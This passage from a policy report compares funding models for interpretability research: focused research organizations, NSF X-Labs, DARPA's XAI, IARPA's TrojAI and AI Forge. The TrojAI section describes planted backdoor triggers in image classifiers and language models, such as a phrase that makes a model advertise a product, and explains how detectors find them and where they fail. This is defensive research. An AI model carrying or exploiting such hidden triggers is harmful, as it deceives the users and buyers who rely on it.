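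Other work has taken longer. De Moura planned to complete the standard library, with stable interfaces, in 2026, but in its plan for September 2026 to February 2027, the Lean FRO hopes only to bring the library's basic parts "close to stabilization". Outsiders also did some of the work in Lean's releases, so a list of releases might give the FRO too much credit. In one release, the computation needed to build Mathlib fell by 9.7%, and a single outside contributor accounted for 8.1 percentage points of that.

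Many people use Lean. De Moura counts over 90,000 installations of its editor extension between the start of 2024 and January 2026, and more than 50 university courses that use it. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model in October 2026, and about 45% of them came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean.

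It is harder to say how much of this is due to the FRO. Lean's online community had 5,000 members in November 2021, well before the FRO existed. AI companies then needed a way to check proofs that their models wrote, and Lean was available. It would surely have grown without a dedicated team, but it might have become slow and unreliable just as demand arrived. De Moura says the project would have been impossible to run without the money. He is not a neutral source, but companies that depend on Lean have since paid toward its upkeep, which is better evidence that the FRO's work matters to them.

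AI has also changed the FRO's work. After AI agents exposed flaws in the kernel, the FRO began to ship Lean with four additional kernels, so that users can check a proof with several independent programs. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close supervision by an FRO engineer. In September 2026 the FRO switched from yearly to six-month plans because its field was changing too quickly. It also decided not to invest in a debugger for now, since AI agents already find and fix many bugs. An interpretability FRO would probably need similarly short plans.

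The Lean FRO's five-year mission ends in mid-2028. The Simons Foundation reports that the FRO will then disband and become a non-profit foundation, like those behind Linux and Rust. As of late 2026 this is still a plan, but a fairly credible one because Lean has wealthy users.

Keeping the people may be harder. The FRO steers new volunteers away from Lean's most critical components, which take deep knowledge to change safely. A foundation would therefore need many of the same engineers. Both founders also have other employers. De Moura works at Amazon, and Ullrich (2026) announced in October that he had joined &Truth, a start-up that works on proving software correct, while keeping his role at the FRO.

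The Lean FRO's largest donor, Amazon, employs its chief architect. In Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*, Amazon's Byron Cook says the company still wants Lean to stay independent because users and auditors can inspect the tools for themselves, which increases trust. AI companies might fund independent interpretability tools for the same reason, but their conflict of interest would be greater because the tools would be used to examine the donors' own products.

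### Two FROs in biology

E11 Bio, founded in 2021, is one of the oldest FROs. It aims to make mapping a brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. Its method, PRISM, labels brain cells with combinations of proteins, which help software follow each cell's long, tangled branches through microscope images.

In December 2024, E11 Bio (2024) previewed a pilot study of part of a mouse's hippocampus, done with several university and institute laboratories, and promised a paper and open methods in early 2025. E11 Bio's *Latest Blog* lists an open-source package for processing microscope images in May 2025, the release of PRISM on October 1, and an open dataset on Amazon's cloud the next day. If the October 1 release was what E11 Bio had promised, it came more than half a year late.

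These are public goods, but still far from the goal. E11 Bio's *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* shows a reconstruction of some of the neurons in 10 million cubic microns (0.01 cubic millimeters) of tissue. A whole mouse brain is roughly 500 cubic millimeters, or 50,000 times that volume. A method that works on the small piece may or may not be cheap at full scale.

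The Parallel Squared Technology Institute develops ways to measure the proteins in many samples at once. In a job advertisement, it gave its goal as a 100-fold increase in throughput. Marblestone and Gamick report methods that raise the number of samples run in parallel nearly 30-fold. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest solid progress toward a target the institute has yet to reach. Numerical measures like these make an FRO much easier to judge, and most interpretability tools have no obvious equivalent.

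Neither E11 Bio nor Parallel Squared seems to have closed. E11 Bio's website still described it as an FRO in mid-2026, five years after it began, and Parallel Squared's page on bioRxiv, a site for biology preprints, lists papers posted in October and November 2026. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in 2025 that the first wave of transitions was under way, but the planned end has not yet been tested at Lean, E11 Bio or Parallel Squared.

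### The National Science Foundation's X-Labs

The US government has started to fund something similar on a larger scale. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 independent "X-Labs", each with $10–50 million a year for seven years. In May 2026 the National Science Foundation announced $1.5 billion over a decade for an initiative of the same name. Watney's plan would have cost at least $1.75 billion.

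In its call for proposals, NSF divides the funding into phases:

- **Phase 0** lasts 9 to 12 months and pays a team up to $1.5 million to refine its plan, budget and governance.
- **Phase 1** lasts 24 to 36 months and pays up to $50 million a year.
- **Phase 2** has no fixed length and is for teams that performed well in Phase 1. NSF may occasionally add a further phase.

A go/no-go decision separates each phase from the next. A lab funded at the maximum would receive as much in one year as the most expensive FRO in Convergent's range receives in total. The $1.5 billion would cover only 30 lab-years at that rate, such as ten labs for three years each, so NSF will have to fund few labs or keep most of them well below the cap.

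NSF pays teams for a milestone once it accepts their evidence that they met it. Teams can earn some of the money by submitting quarterly reports, but substantially more has to be tied to measurable technical progress. This is closer to DARPA's approach than to the one Convergent ended up with. NSF lets teams renegotiate milestones and expects even good teams to miss some of the risky ones, but a team whose payroll depends on its milestones still has a reason to propose easy ones.

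The labs must also be independent. A team has to control its own money, hiring, research direction and intellectual property, and make decisions "in days not weeks". Its board must not overlap with a parent institution's. The board rule could be awkward for Convergent, which sits on the boards of its FROs. NSF allows a host organization in Phase 0, so a team from Convergent would have time to change its structure.

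NSF has announced five topics, in roughly these areas:

| Topic | Call for proposals |
|---|---|
| Scientific instruments for sensing and imaging | May 2026 |
| Connections and light-based components for quantum systems | May 2026 |
| AI for physical systems | September 2026 |
| From genetic sequence to biological function | October 2026 |
| Computation at the limit of physics | November 2026 |

On December 7, 2026, NSF announced its first selections. It intends to give Phase 0 awards to seven teams working on scientific instruments. One is Theia Labs, a Convergent project to map proteins and sugar molecules inside tissue, and another is based at MIT. The awards can total at most $10.5 million, less than 1% of the budget.

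None of the topics is interpretability, although in September NSF asked the public to suggest more. The general rules could also be an obstacle, because they exclude proposals whose main purpose is to develop testbeds or data centers, as well as technologies that already attract substantial private investment. NSF may have meant the testbed exclusion for shared test facilities more than for practice models with known answers. But it expects results beyond papers and datasets, so a feature dictionary alone would be a weak proposal. NSF also wants technology that private investors will eventually scale up, whereas an FRO can aim to give its product away forever.

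### Thin evidence and the critics' case

FROs appear to have had no independent evaluation comparable to the National Academies' studies of ARPA-E. Most of what is known comes from case histories by Convergent, the FROs themselves and their donors, without a comparison group of similar projects that failed to get funding. Convergent chose the projects, raised money for them and wrote up the lessons. It is also the only organization dedicated to creating FROs that Marblestone and Gamick know of, so it is hard to tell whether the format works or one incubator is good at choosing projects. Convergent Research's *A mission control for frontier technology* announces that Marblestone stepped down as chief executive on December 1, 2026, which may soon make this clearer.

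X-Labs could produce better evidence, because NSF will choose among the Phase 0 teams and researchers could later compare those that narrowly made it into Phase 1 with those that narrowly missed. Watney favors treating the initiative as an experiment, but says in *NSF to Issue Large, ‘Flexible’ Grants to Nontraditional Teams* (Zhang, 2025) that it is not a true experiment "unless there's some way for the thing to fail". He also warns that large grants make funding the wrong team more costly, and that NSF has to supervise teams without controlling them too tightly.

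*For-Profit Micro Focused Research Organizations* makes the related criticism that an FRO is such a large investment that funders need to be fairly confident of its impact beforehand, whereas a new academic lab can try something risky and change direction cheaply. The post suggests starting with perhaps $10 million from investors and a modest first product. It argues that the need to make a profit forces a company to provide something customers value, while academics can go on publishing work that nobody uses.

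The advice to start small is sound, and Convergent has moved in that direction. The case for investors looks weaker for a tool like Lean. Investors have readily funded companies built on it. One of them, Pramaana Labs, launched in June 2026 with $27 million, more than five times what Simons Foundation International gave to the Lean FRO. Harmonic, which calls Lean the backbone of its mission, gave $300,000. Economists would predict this pattern for a public good. Amazon's gift shows that a large user will sometimes give more, but a new tool has no large users yet.

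Another objection, raised by UIDP, a network that connects universities and companies, is that some projects need more than five years and that a fixed term interrupts scientists' careers. Extending the term would help a biology project that is almost finished. Software has no such finishing point, so the Lean FRO plans to close and continue its work in a foundation, which will need its own donors.

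## What did earlier ARPA-style programs on explaining and inspecting AI achieve?

Two finished US programs applied the ARPA model to problems close to interpretability. DARPA's Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and tried to build AI systems that could explain their decisions to their users. TrojAI, funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran from 2020 until about the end of 2024 and developed ways to detect hidden behaviors that an attacker had planted in a model. IARPA does for US intelligence agencies roughly what DARPA does for the military.

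### A plan built around users

Gunning, XAI's first program manager, designed the program for people who depend on an AI system but did not build it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) gives two examples: an intelligence analyst deciding which of a system's recommendations to pursue, and an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous drone. Each should understand why the system acted as it did, when it would fail and when to trust it.

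The program had two technical areas. In the larger one, Gunning expected 8 to 12 teams to build explainable systems, at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year per team. Every team needed experts in both machine learning and human-computer interaction, because it had to deliver a model and an interface that explained the model to users. In the other area, a single team would summarize what psychologists know about explanation and turn it into a computational model. DARPA selected 11 teams to build systems and one team of psychologists. At the planned rates, the 11 teams would have cost $35–88 million over four years, somewhat more than a typical FRO.

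Gunning wanted a portfolio of approaches. Some teams changed neural networks so that they learned more explainable features, or trained a second network to produce explanations. Others used models that are easier to understand, such as decision trees. A third group treated a model as a black box and used its responses to build a simpler approximation of it.

Several projects resembled today's interpretability research. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe a team at Raytheon BBN that matched single neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so that a system could justify calling something a bicycle. Charles River Analytics looked for familiar concepts inside a network, then added or removed them to learn how they affected its output. A team at Oregon State University trained an extra network to extract a sparse set of features behind each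 decision, which experts then labeled. This loosely resembles a feature dictionary, though it covered one decision at a time.

DARPA cared more about the user than the mechanism, however. Gunning and Aha write that the agency preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" because its aim was human understanding. They also argue that researchers cannot measure the quality of an explanation automatically and have to test whether it helps people. For the first evaluations, in late 2018, users were to do a task under four conditions:

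- with the AI system but no explanations
- with the same system and full explanations
- with the same system and partial explanations
- with a leading system that could not explain itself

Comparing the first two conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. The last condition tests whether the explainable system is worth having, since it might be less accurate than an ordinary one. The teams could measure whether users liked the explanations, could predict the system's behavior, did the task better, and knew when to rely on the system. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

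Two parts of the plan changed. Gunning had intended to let teams choose their own test problems for the first 18 months, then give them all common problems set by the evaluator. By 2019, the plan was for developers and the evaluator to choose the later problems together. The psychologists had also been expected to develop a computational model to predict how well an explanation worked, but by then their task was to develop a theoretical model instead.

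The first change probably made the program easier to run, because the teams had little in common. Their early problems included spotting pedestrians, playing StarCraft II and recognizing the steps in cooking videos. But without shared problems, nobody could easily tell which approach worked best, and an ARPA manager needs to know that to move money between teams.

### What the user studies found

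Turek, then the program's manager, reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that its studies had involved 12,700 participants by the end of the program. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment. The other 10,800, or 85%, took part unsupervised, for example on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk.

Turek's main conclusions were that:

- users preferred systems that explained their decisions
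- explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need them
- explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were especially valuable in unusual cases
- the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse
- the results of the measures could change over time
- users trusted a system significantly more if they could also give it advice

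The preference for explanations is the least informative of these findings, because people may like an explanation that doesn't help them. The findings about difficulty and errors are more useful, because they imply that a study using easy tasks, or an AI that is nearly always right, could miss a real benefit. Turek gives no effect sizes, though, so the size of the benefit is unclear even in favorable conditions.

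The result on trust is also ambiguous. XAI aimed for *appropriate* trust, meaning that users should rely on a system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong, so extra trust in an unreliable system would be a failure. In this case the extra trust had some justification, since Turek reports that written advice from users also made a self-driving system safer.

In one of the more convincing studies, researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on an algorithm that detects a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in medical images. They explained its diagnoses to radiologists by showing them examples chosen to teach how it decides. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had a collapsed lung. This suggests that they had learned something about the algorithm, rather than making their own diagnosis and assuming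 that it would agree. They had not necessarily learned anything about its internal computations.

Explanation methods sometimes improved the AI itself. Guided zoom, a technique from the University of California, Berkeley, checks whether a classifier's evidence for a decision resembles the evidence it relied on in training. It raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. Gunning had used a notional graph to illustrate the assumption that more explainable systems tend to be less accurate. These gains are modest, but they are evidence against that assumption.

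### The toolkit after the program

DARPA's official page for the XAI program, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also promised a library of software modules that others could refine and use in defense or commercial products. The result is the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which describes itself as a searchable repository of independent contributions combined with a more integrated software framework.

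The integrated part needed more time and money. Kitware, a software company that had worked on XAI, built the toolkit's first version in a one-year follow-on project. *Xaitk-Saliency*, a 2023 paper by Kitware engineers Hu, Tunison and colleagues, describes the main package, which produces saliency maps. These maps highlight the parts of an input that mattered most to a model's output.

In November 2024 the Chief Digital and AI Office, which like DARPA is part of the Pentagon, awarded a $2.2 million contract for further work on XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how well vision models handle altered images, according to Kitware (2024). The software therefore still had a paid maintainer more than three years after the program ended. That is a decent outcome for research software, but one government customer is weak evidence of wide use.

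The toolkit covers less than the program did. XAITK lists image classification, image similarity, object detection and reinforcement learning (training by reward) among the tasks its main package supports. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the current focus as computer vision.

XAI ended before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and large language models have probably made the program less relevant to interpretability. A saliency map is a natural way to explain why a model classified a photo as a truck. It is much less informative about a model that writes several paragraphs, especially for judging whether the model is deceiving its user. The lessons from XAI's user studies remain more relevant because they concern people. Anyone testing whether an interpretability tool helps a human auditor could still use the program's four conditions.

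### Sealed tests for hidden triggers

A trojan, also called a backdoor, is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In TrojAI's early tests, the trigger could be a small colored polygon on a traffic sign, which made an image classifier mistake one type of sign for another. In a later test, a trigger phrase made a language model answer a question correctly and then advertise a fictional product.

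*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, describes the situation IARPA had in mind. A buyer receives a finished model and cannot inspect its training data. The buyer needs an automatic detector that takes in the model and returns the probability that it contains a trojan.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) led the testing. For most rounds, it trained a new collection of models, put trojans in about half of them, and divided the collection into training, test and holdout sets. It released the training set so that teams could develop their detectors, then scored the detectors on the secret test set. It also kept the holdout set secret, because teams could use repeated submissions to tune their detectors to the test set without seeing it.

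Teams sent NIST their software in a standard package, as often as every 12 hours or so. NIST ran it on machines without internet access and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. NIST didn't give the teams the test models because a researcher might have found the trojans by hand, and IARPA wanted detectors that worked without human help. The procedure made extra work for the teams, since research code often needs its author to keep it running.

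The leaderboard was also open to researchers whom IARPA did not fund, but Reese and colleagues write that the wider research community was less involved than they had hoped.

Over the program, the evaluators produced 19,264 models in 27 collections:

| Type of model | Collections | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 |
| Language models for a single task | 6 | 6,882 |
| Cybersecurity | 6 | 2,568 |
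| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 |
| Object detection | 2 | 918 |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 |

Large language models made up only 1% of the models in TrojAI, and none had more than about 9 billion parameters. The program could not easily have started on them sooner, because it relied on open-weight models and Meta did not release its first LLaMA models until February 2023. TrojAI's first round on large language models followed in April 2024.

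The program's first round had 1,000 models for training detectors and 100 for testing them, but the April 2024 round had 12 of each. The evaluators cut the training sets partly on purpose, because a real buyer would have few known trojans to learn from, but that reason doesn't apply to the test sets. Training time must also have played a part, since even a simple image classifier took 5 to 10 hours to train on a high-end GPU.

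### Targets and scores

TrojAI gave its teams a numerical target. In the early rounds NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which rewards a detector for assigning a high probability to the right answer. If *y* is 1 for a model with a trojan and 0 for a clean one, and *p* is the detector's estimated probability of a trojan, the score for that model is

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)]

and NIST averaged this over all the models. Lower is better. A detector that always answers 50% scores about 0.69, and the target was half that, 0.345. A detector would reach it by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% every time.

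Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes severely. A detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a trojan incurs a loss of 4.6 on that model, more than 13 times the target. Many early detectors were usually right but overconfident, so their developers spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers, which improved the score without improving detection.

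The program therefore switched to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen trojaned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. This removed the incentive to fine-tune probabilities, but it also made the test less like the problem a buyer faces. Someone with a single model to check has nothing to rank it against and needs to know what score should cause alarm.

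Such a buyer would also encounter trojans far less often than the teams did, since about half the models in TrojAI's tests had them. If one model in a thousand had a trojan, a detector that caught 95% of trojans and wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would raise about 50 false alarms for every trojan it found. Reese and colleagues call false positives a persistent challenge even in TrojAI's tests.

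The target separated good approaches from bad ones. In the image round of February 2021, the first submission from a team that included Purdue and Rutgers performed poorly. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the secret models, a sign that the detector had memorized its training examples. The fifth beat the target. Another team made many submissions and never came close to it. Detectors did not do noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams do not seem to have gamed the leaderboard.

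Success in one round often failed to carry over to another. A team from the company ARM and the University of California, San Diego, did well in the image round of December 2020, but the same detectors performed poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. The team that included Purdue and Rutgers got better over time at carrying its success from one round to another. Every team had to do substantial new work to move from images to text.

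The best scores came from the April 2024 round, in which four teams reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on large language models. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if half of the 12 test models had trojans, random guessing would rank them perfectly about once in 924 attempts. But 12 models are too few to rule out fairly common errors. A detector that misjudged one model in ten on average would still get all 12 right 28% of the time.

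The trojans in this round were also unusually easy to find. The evaluators had trained models to recognize fixed phrases, such as "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a model given the first word would often produce the rest. To qualify for the round, every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time, but an attacker may accept a trigger that works only occasionally if many people use the model.

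The evaluators later tested the four perfect detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less reliably. Some detectors did much worse, and one did about as poorly as random guessing. In a similar experiment for an earlier round on question answering, the median drop was less than 0.05. Less reliable triggers are therefore not always harder to detect, but the perfect scores depended partly on which models the organizers had allowed into the test.

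Two main detection methods emerged. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behavior, which takes much more computing but did better as models grew. Neural Cleanse, an influential version of trigger inversion, appeared in 2019, before TrojAI's teams started work, so the program mostly refined an existing idea.

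Reese and colleagues conclude that TrojAI achieved its core objectives. They also describe large language models as an unsolved "security crisis", in which the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new triggers make traditional detection obsolete. For example, the trigger can be a whole topic, such as computer science, instead of a fixed phrase. These conclusions are compatible because the program set its objectives when most of its targets were small image and text classifiers.

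### Trojans that nobody planted

TrojAI's organizers knew which models they had tampered with, but they could not always tell from this whether a detector was wrong. A clean model can learn a misleading shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger, and Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses natural trojans. A detector that flagged such a model would lose points, although it might have found a real vulnerability.

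NIST tried to limit the confusion by making its models as accurate and as resistant to manipulated inputs as it reasonably could. This made the scoring fairer, but it probably also gave the clean models fewer flaws than the models a buyer would encounter. Current testbeds for language models, such as AuditBench, also rely on planted behaviors and could have a similar problem.

A correct detection also may not explain anything, since weight analysis can flag a model without identifying the trigger or what it does. Late in the program, the evaluators ran experiments that came closer to interpretability. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recognize when a trojan was active in the large language models from April 2024. The average ROC-AUC was 0.935 using the best layer for each trojan, and the signal was usually present by the fifth of 32 layers.

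These probes could not replace a detector, because the evaluators needed to know the trigger to train them. Their performance also depended on how the evaluators had trained the trojan into the model. The average was 0.998 when the model was trained to respond immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text. Reese and colleagues also see potential in sparse autoencoders, but report that these had difficulty isolating the features of a specific trojan without more supervised methods.

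Another experiment tested whether people could recognize a trigger that software had reconstructed. The evaluators entered a tool called FEUD in a 2024 competition, where 100 people tried to identify each trigger from a list of eight options. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognized a clownfish, but only 5% recognized elephant skin, which is below chance. FEUD was built for triggers that cover a small patch of an image, and it did badly when the trigger was a texture or style. It still had the second-highest average in the competition.

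### Human understanding or a known answer

The two programs overlapped briefly when researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an XAI tool to help a person look for trojans in TrojAI's models. Turek reports that, as of September 2020, the person with the tool did better than the automated systems of the time. This result would not have counted on TrojAI's leaderboard, because the rules ruled out human help, so whether the tool succeeded depends heavily on the measure used. The researchers also found that an attacker can exploit a trojan without the exact trigger, so people other than the original attacker could use it.

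TrojAI was much easier to score than XAI because its tests had known answers. NIST could run a new detector within hours and tell its developers whether it had improved, while an XAI team had to recruit people and run another experiment. NIST's scores were also comparable across teams, but they did not measure whether anyone understood a model better, which was the goal of XAI. An interpretability program would probably benefit from both automatic tests for frequent feedback and occasional studies with people to check that the tools are useful to them.

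Two cases are too few to show that programs with known answers succeed more often. XAI and TrojAI differed in agency, subject and years, and any of these could explain a difference in their results. People who managed or worked on the programs also wrote the main accounts of both. There is also no comparison with similar researchers on ordinary grants, who were improving both explanations and trojan detection during the same period.

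TrojAI offers some evidence on one feature of the ARPA model, paying several teams to work on the same problem. When the evaluators combined detectors from different teams, the combinations outperformed those built from a single team's detectors. The teams had evidently found partly different signals, which a single FRO might have missed. But the gains were less consistent on the holdout models.

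TrojAI's most reusable products are its published models and its open-source testing software. The evaluators also had 28,235 spare models, some surplus and others rejected for failing the entry criteria. The rejected models supplied the less reliable triggers that exposed the weakness of the detectors with perfect scores. But the collections are of little help in studying the systems that now matter most. Reese and colleagues list larger frontier models, advanced reasoning models and AI agents among the gaps. Anyone who wants to test detectors on those systems, including AI Forge, a US interpretability program launched in 2026, will need new models with new trojans.

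## How is AI Forge, the 2026 US program on interpretability, organized, and how far does it follow the ARPA model?

AI Forge is a research program that DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched in June 2026. It offers US universities one-year projects on making AI systems easier to understand, control and protect from attack. Like XAI, it has a DARPA program manager and outside research teams. But a council approves the projects, and AI companies helped write the agenda.

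### From the White House to 15 challenges

AI Forge began as a recommendation in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. The White House's science office led work on the plan, which drew on more than 10,000 public comments (House Science Committee, 2026). The plan called for DARPA, with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to lead a technology program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Control here means making sure a system does what its operators intend, and adversarial robustness means that it keeps working under deliberate attack. CAISI is part of NIST, which led TrojAI's testing.

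In January 2026, eight frontier AI companies met chief AI officers from more than 15 military and intelligence agencies at an AI Forge workshop. The problems they agreed on became the 15 challenges in the program's research agenda, DARPA's *AI Forge*, with five challenges in each of the three subjects.

DARPA argues that the military needs AI its operators can audit, but that companies see no quick profit in the research. This resembles the public-goods argument for interpretability tools. Matthew Marge, AI Forge's program manager, goes further in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), saying the market will not solve the problem on its own. In DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), he adds that some research needs both the computing power of a large company and the depth of a university. The claim that companies neglect this research is more convincing for military uses than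 for interpretability as a whole, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind already fund some interpretability research.

### The interpretability challenges

In plain words, the five interpretability challenges are to:

1. find out which mechanisms inside a model cause its decisions, well enough to predict how it will behave under stress
2. work out why a system failed after a long series of interactions, without looking inside the model
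3. automate explanations for different kinds of users and data, and keep checking that they are true
4. explain how an AI agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory
5. evaluate AI systems that do scientific research, even when they surpass the experts who check them

The first is closest to research that uses feature dictionaries, though DARPA does not ask for a dictionary. The third addresses the danger that an automated system could write a fluent explanation that doesn't match what the model did. XAI found that users prefer systems that provide explanations, so they might well trust such an explanation. The fifth is more about checking a model's results than explaining the model.

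Most of the interpretability challenges call for new methods, which may or may not become shared tools. The second includes tools for monitoring deployed systems and keeping verifiable records of what they did, and the fifth includes new ways to evaluate scientific work. DARPA also wants realistic benchmarks for interpretability in general, but its most explicit requests for infrastructure are under control and robustness. One control challenge calls for realistic test environments for AI agents, and one robustness challenge calls for common metrics, benchmark suites and testbeds. These would measure whether a system is reliable or resists attack, not whether an explanation of it is correct.

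Still, DARPA plans to judge AI Forge partly by whether it creates shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. A team that wants to build infrastructure therefore has a reasonable case, but it has to present the tool as an answer to one of the research challenges.

DARPA said it would update the challenges every six months, and the second set is quite different from the first. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the front page of the program's online portal, lists nine challenges under four subjects. Only two, predicting failures as they emerge and establishing what caused them, are under interpretability. The scientific challenge has moved to a new subject called AI assurance. Automated explanations and agents no longer have their own interpretability challenges, although a project on either could probably still fit.

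Both remaining challenges concern failures, so someone who wants to map how a model works when nothing has gone wrong would now have to argue that the map helps predict or diagnose a failure.

### From abstract to demonstration

A non-profit, Riverside Research, administers the program, and the company GovSignals runs the portal. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes a process with roughly these steps:

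1. A university joins the AI Forge forum.
2. Riverside posts a call, and the university may submit one abstract of up to five pages, on one challenge.
3. The Governing Council, which DARPA leads with NSF as co-lead, invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day.
4. The council chooses the winners after hearing the pitches.
5. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winning university.
6. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

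A new call should follow about every six months, and losing teams may revise their ideas and resubmit them if the ideas fit the new challenges.

The forum listed 129 institutions in August 2026, including MIT, Berkeley, and Northeastern, where the team behind NNsight and NDIF is based. Stanford and Princeton were not listed. Before opening the forum, DARPA asked universities to describe their capabilities, and it reports nearly 130 responses.

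The limit of one abstract per university keeps the number of proposals manageable and gives small universities as many chances as large ones. It also leaves part of the selection to the universities. One with good groups in both interpretability and robustness has to choose between them, and its administrators may know little about either subject. Researchers can partly get around the limit by joining a team led by another university.

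In its June request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA expected projects to cost from $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first call capped them at $1.5 million, including overhead. The cap excludes computing, which has no fixed ceiling. Teams estimate the cloud computing and model credits they need. This could make a large feature dictionary affordable for a university.

The program also expects teams to release their work under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone, including researchers and companies outside the program, use, change and sell the software. This commitment is firmer than in June, when DARPA planned to share results among the forum's participants and only preferred open licenses.

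DARPA has tried fast awards before. At a 2024 pitch day on AI and biotechnology, it chose 42 of 77 presenters for awards of $100,000 to $300,000, and 29 of the winners were new to the agency, according to DARPA. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* describes a series of small AI projects the agency has run, designed to start within three months of a call. AI Forge applies a similar approach to projects that can be at least five times as large as the pitch-day awards.

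### No winners announced by late November

The deadline for the first call was August 24, 2026, according to the grant-listing website Granted AI. Three months later, the portal still listed no winning projects and gave October 23, already a month past, as the release date for the next schedule. The council may have chosen teams whose subcontracts Riverside is still negotiating. But speed is one of the program's main selling points, and DARPA had asked universities whether they could sign a subcontract within 30 days of selection. Sixteen months after the AI Action Plan, there was no public sign that any research had started.

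The AI companies' role is just as unclear. Under Marge's plan, they would provide computing and credits for their models in return for intellectual property, early software releases, contact with new talent, and help from DARPA with security clearances for their facilities. DARPA has not named the eight companies at the workshop or announced what any of them will contribute. The government has been more open about the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that applies AI to science. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) names Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the mission's contributors.

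For interpretability, the kind of access matters more than the amount. Credits normally pay for a model's answers, not access to its activations. That is enough for the second challenge, which rules out looking inside the model, but not for the first, which is about internal mechanisms. A team could study the activations of an open-weight model on cloud computers, but it could then only assume that its findings also apply to a frontier model. Neither DARPA nor Marge promises that universities will be able to read the activations of a company's private model, so AI Forge teams may be unable to check that assumption.

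Anthropic's participation in AI Forge is particularly uncertain. In May 2026 the Pentagon made deals with seven AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, but left out Anthropic because of a dispute over safety restrictions on military use (Martin 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*). Anthropic's absence would be a loss because it built the best-known feature dictionary. However, those deals were about using models rather than studying them, and Anthropic still works with other parts of the government, including on the Genesis Mission.

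### How AI Forge differs from a classic program

| | Classic ARPA-style program | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the agenda | The program manager's own proposal | The White House, then a workshop with companies and agencies |
| Choice of projects | The manager, with the director's approval | The Governing Council |
| Length of a project | Often several years (four in XAI) | 12 months |
| Money for each team | $0.8–2 million a year in the XAI plan | Up to $1.5 million, plus computing |
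| Checks along the way | Regular reports and milestones | A final demonstration, with no published milestones before it |
| Handover | The manager has to find a user | Possible users take part from the start |

The four elements of the ARPA model are a flexible organization, bottom-up design, discretion and active management. AI Forge follows the model most closely in its flexible organization. A non-profit that handles subcontracts can probably move faster than a government office. Its design was much less bottom-up than usual, because the White House chose the three subjects before Marge and the workshop worked out the details.

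It is unclear how much discretion Marge has. DARPA leads the council, so his opinion may well decide most cases. But if several agencies have to agree, they may avoid the proposals that divide them. ARPA-E's managers, by contrast, tended to pick proposals on which reviewers disagreed. A council does have an advantage later in a project, because an agency that helped to choose the project is more likely to want the result. Stealth aircraft nearly failed for lack of support from the Air Force.

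Teams may get plenty of advice, because DARPA says the forum will "fund, guide, and manage" the projects, and Marge's plan includes liaisons from the companies. The threat of cancellation is weaker than in a longer program, because stopping a project after six months would save at most about $750,000 and some computing. The council's main power is to refuse a team more money in a later round.

Even that power will take time to have an effect. If calls come every six months, the council will choose its second group of projects when the first is halfway through. The third selection is the first that could draw on a final demonstration. A classic ARPA program, by contrast, can move money between teams while they are still working.

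The yearly budget for a team is quite normal. An AI Forge team at the cap would spend more per year than the average ARPA-E project, which spent about $0.9 million. The program as a whole still looks modest. DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. Ten projects at the cap would cost $15 million before computing costs, less than the cheapest FRO in Convergent's range or one year of a fully funded NSF X-Lab. Those projects would also have to cover control and robustness as well as interpretability.

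### Can a one-year project leave a lasting tool?

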